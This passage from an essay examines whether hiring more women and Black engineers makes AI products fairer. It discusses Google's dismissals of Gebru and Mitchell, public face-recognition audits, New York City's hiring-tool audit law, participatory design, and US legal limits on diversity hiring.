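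Gebru says Google fired her and had wanted her gone for some time because she spoke up about Black people and women. Google's objection to the paper looks weak. The draft had 128 references, and Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature review. The conference later accepted the paper. But Gebru had set conditions for staying. One colleague told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and Google said managers gave her so little detail because they feared she would spread it around the company. By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her removal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

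Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. She had used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In Axios's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had broken its security policies and taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said the company fired her after she raised concerns about race and sex. Both statements could be true. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), published the day she was fired, quotes her as saying that Google was punishing the team for the trauma of losing Gebru.

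"They wanted to have my presence, but not me exactly," Gebru said in NPR's *Ousted Black Google Researcher*. Her case fits the distinction, but it doesn't show that race or sex decided the outcome. Leslie Miley, a former Google employee, thought the company would have treated a white man differently, but that can't be tested. Mitchell, who is white, was out within three months, but she had been defending Gebru, so the two cases aren't independent. Another employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, Google's oldest and most powerful businesses. That would explain why the team could change the pronouns in Smart Reply but could not publish a survey of known risks.

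In response, Google began to consider progress on diversity when assessing its top executives and put Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive, in charge of its combined responsible AI teams. It also gave lawyers and product teams more say over research on sensitive or commercial subjects.

### Profit, class and beliefs

Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker argued in WIRED's *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) that research paid for by a company can never escape the company's need for revenue. If so, insiders of any background will lose when they oppose the employer's interests. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes asking many senior people to help keep the company to its commitment against autonomous weapons. Nearly all declined. The employee lost that dispute, which had nothing to do with the sex or race of the staff.

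Class may also matter more than race or sex for some needs. Mansbridge's later article describes a growing distrust between working-class voters and legislators, few of whom now come from working-class families. An engineer who has cleaned offices at night may understand why a patient can't attend a morning appointment better than a colleague who shares only the patient's race. I know of no count of AI staff by class that would let us compare companies.

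Others would give more weight to job candidates' beliefs than to their identity. Mansbridge notes that the Congressional Black Caucus opposed Clarence Thomas, a Black conservative, when President George H. W. Bush nominated him to the Supreme Court. A company that wants fairer systems might do better to hire people who care about fairness. But in the experiment with 400 engineers, implicit bias scores did not predict who wrote fairer programs, so selecting people by that test has no more support than selecting them by sex.

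Defenders of step 5 can reply that a group needs enough members to have influence, so nobody should expect much from a few isolated people. Gebru was one of the only Black women at Google Research. In a 1999 article, Mansbridge gives four reasons why a group needs more than one representative. Several representatives develop ideas together that one would not develop alone. They find it easier to voice an unpopular view, and others find it easier to believe them. They can sit on all the committees where the details get settled. They also disagree with each other, which shows everyone else that the group has no single opinion.

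A simple calculation illustrates the third reason. If 5 per cent of a company's engineers are Black and it assigns all its engineers at random to teams of eight, about 66 per cent of the teams will have no Black member, and only 6 per cent will have two or more. If 12 per cent of the engineers are Black, those figures become 36 and 25 per cent.

Hiring more women and Black workers does not by itself give them authority, though. Patents were much more likely to concern women's health when a woman led the team of inventors than when women were listed further down. After Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI, a woman on the staff circulated a memo that, according to The Information, argued that women who already played a big role behind the scenes should hold more visible leadership posts. Mansbridge cites the political scientist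 Virginia Sapiro, who called descriptive representation of women "a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient". "Not sufficient" seems right for AI companies, but "necessary" is too strong, because some companies have repaired their products without such representation.

### Public audits

The best example is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the sequel to Gender Shades. In August 2018, about 15 months after the first test, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the same three services. They added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each service classified as men.

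| Service | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies improved greatly, and they can't have changed much of their workforce in 15 months. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity caused the improvement, but it doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well. The named companies may also have focused on photographs like the ones in the test.

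The audit is not quite an argument against diversity, because Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji are all Black women, and personal experience led Buolamwini to the subject. Raji had earlier worked at Clarifai, an AI start-up, where her team found that the company's filter for nudity and violence was more likely to flag pictures of people of colour. The three women had a large effect on companies that did not employ them to find such faults. After Google's treatment of Gebru, Raji told Simonite that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

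Outside pressure on companies over AI bias can backfire. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave about 500 Americans with management experience two business cases, one on hiring and one on lending, and asked whether the company should adopt an AI system. Between the cases, some of them read an article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable. Reading it made them 0.28 standard deviations less willing to recommend the system and more inclined to expect lawsuits and bad publicity. Yet in both cases the existing human process was more unequal than the software. An article that compared AI with human decisions had the opposite effect. A campaign that only tells managers how biased their software is could therefore send applicants back to more biased recruiters, whose decisions are harder to audit.

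### Data, compulsory tests and the people affected

Better data and labels have the strongest experimental support of any remedy. In the experiment with 400 engineers, sound data reduced bias most and made rewards more effective. In the care-management software, a better label closed most of the gap. These fixes can improve accuracy and allocation, but they don't address products that nobody has thought of building, and they depend on the company wanting to make them.

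A law can make companies test for gaps they would rather not know about. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The law also sets no pass mark. American oximeter rules had a similar weakness, since a device could pass with a large error on dark skin. How much a compulsory test achieves depends on the standard companies must meet and how likely anyone is to check.

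Companies can also involve the people a system affects in designing it. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that moves donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations that received the food each helped to build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where a donation should go. The paper reports that the process led to a fairer distribution and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. This was one small service whose managers wanted advice. In Flint, officials did not want it, and residents needed laboratories and years of campaigning to be heard. A company can ignore the people it involves in design, just as it can ignore the people it hires.

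| Remedy | Senses of serving it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring more women and Black builders | Proceeds directly; problem choice if they lead | Recruits may lack influence |
| Public audits | Accuracy, allocation and some kinds of depiction | Outsiders must be able to test the product |
| Better data, labels and incentives | Accuracy and allocation | The company must want the repair |
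| Compulsory testing by group | Accuracy and allocation | Weak rules and weak enforcement |
| Involving affected people in design | Problem choice, allocation and depiction | The company can ignore them |

Hiring is therefore a slow and uncertain remedy for a known performance gap. The case for it is stronger when nobody has thought of the problem, and design work with patients can also help in such cases. Hiring is the only one of the five remedies that directly gives women and Black workers a share of the salaries.

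### The end of hiring targets

Google used to say in its annual reports to investors that it was committed to "growing a workforce that is representative of the users we serve". In February 2025 it dropped that line and told employees that it was ending some of its diversity hiring targets (Liedtke, 2025, *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*). Women's share of leadership rose from 26.7 to 32.8 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the targets were in force. It is unclear whether the targets caused the rise, because Liedtke does not compare Google with a company that had none.

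Google said that, as a federal contractor, it was reviewing its programmes in light of court decisions and executive orders. An order from President Trump had threatened contractors that ran "illegal" diversity programmes. They could face claims for three times the government's losses under a law against defrauding it. Liedtke notes that companies had trouble knowing which programmes the administration would consider illegal.

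Lucas, the EEOC's chair, told NPR that a decision becomes unlawful if race or sex motivates it "in whole or in part". Her test is close to the wording of Title VII, the main American law against discrimination at work. Since 1991 that law has forbidden decisions in which race or sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that employees from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than other employees. In a message to employers that year, Lucas also warned them not to use their workforce figures to justify treating employees differently.

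Older rulings gave employers more freedom. In 1987 the Supreme Court let a county transport agency in California count a woman's sex in her favour when it promoted her, because women held none of its 238 skilled craft jobs. An AI company that relied on this ruling now would take a large risk, given the commission's position and the Court's 2023 decision against considering race in university admissions.

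### What employers may still do

Much of what helps companies hire more women and Black workers does not require preferring anyone. Suppose a company expects to hire 20 engineers from 200 applicants, 30 of them women, and the women and men are equally qualified. It will hire about three women. If it advertises more widely, gets 400 applicants, 100 of them women, and judges them by the same test without seeing their names, it will hire about five. The men face more competition, but none loses a job because of his sex.

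Employers may also change a test before they give it. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court added that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair chance. Carnegie Mellon made this sort of change when it stopped requiring programming experience. Employers can still investigate harassment, compare pay, and open mentoring to everybody. Several of West and colleagues' workplace recommendations would pass Lucas's test, such as publishing how a company grades and promotes people, but tying executives' rewards to the number of women they hire probably would not.

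In February 2025, 16 state attorneys general, led by those of Massachusetts and Illinois, issued guidance defending such programmes. They argued that an executive order cannot make lawful practices illegal, and recommended wide recruitment, interview panels and standard criteria for judging candidates. Defenders also argue that hiring without such programmes isn't neutral. When identical applications get fewer replies under Black names, an employer that does nothing is letting race affect its decisions. That is a strong reason to check and correct the process, but it doesn't by itself justify preferring a particular Black applicant, who may never have applied to that employer before.

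The argument about products is an especially poor legal basis for hiring. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex in the rare cases where the job itself depends on it, but it has no such exception for race. The makers of the symptom checker therefore can't choose a Black engineer on the ground that she will understand Black patients. They can look for someone who has worked in a rural clinic or who speaks African American English, if they consider applicants of any race. But in July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations with federal funding that requirements such as "lived experience" can be unlawful if they serve as a substitute for race.

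### Fair hiring without the product argument

A company that rejects a qualified woman because she is a woman wrongs her, whether or not she would have improved its speech recogniser. White men do not have to show that their presence makes software better for white men before they are protected from discrimination. The experiments with matched applications are evidence for this argument for fair hiring, and the experiment with 400 engineers is not evidence against it.

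Mansbridge identifies other benefits of descriptive representation that don't depend on what the representatives achieve. Seeing members of a group in office can weaken the belief that the group is unfit to rule, and make government seem more legitimate to people it once excluded. Hiring may have similar effects in an industry as powerful as AI, although her evidence concerns legislatures. Well-paid jobs are also worth having whether or not the people hired change what is built.

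Arguing for fair hiring on the grounds that it improves products can harm the people it is meant to help. If a company hires Black engineers to make its models fairer and the models don't improve, an executive may conclude that the hiring failed. The recruits may also be given extra work. Gebru complained in her email that colleagues kept asking her to work on diversity on top of her research. A Black engineer who wants to make chips run faster deserves a fair interview as much as one who wants to study bias.
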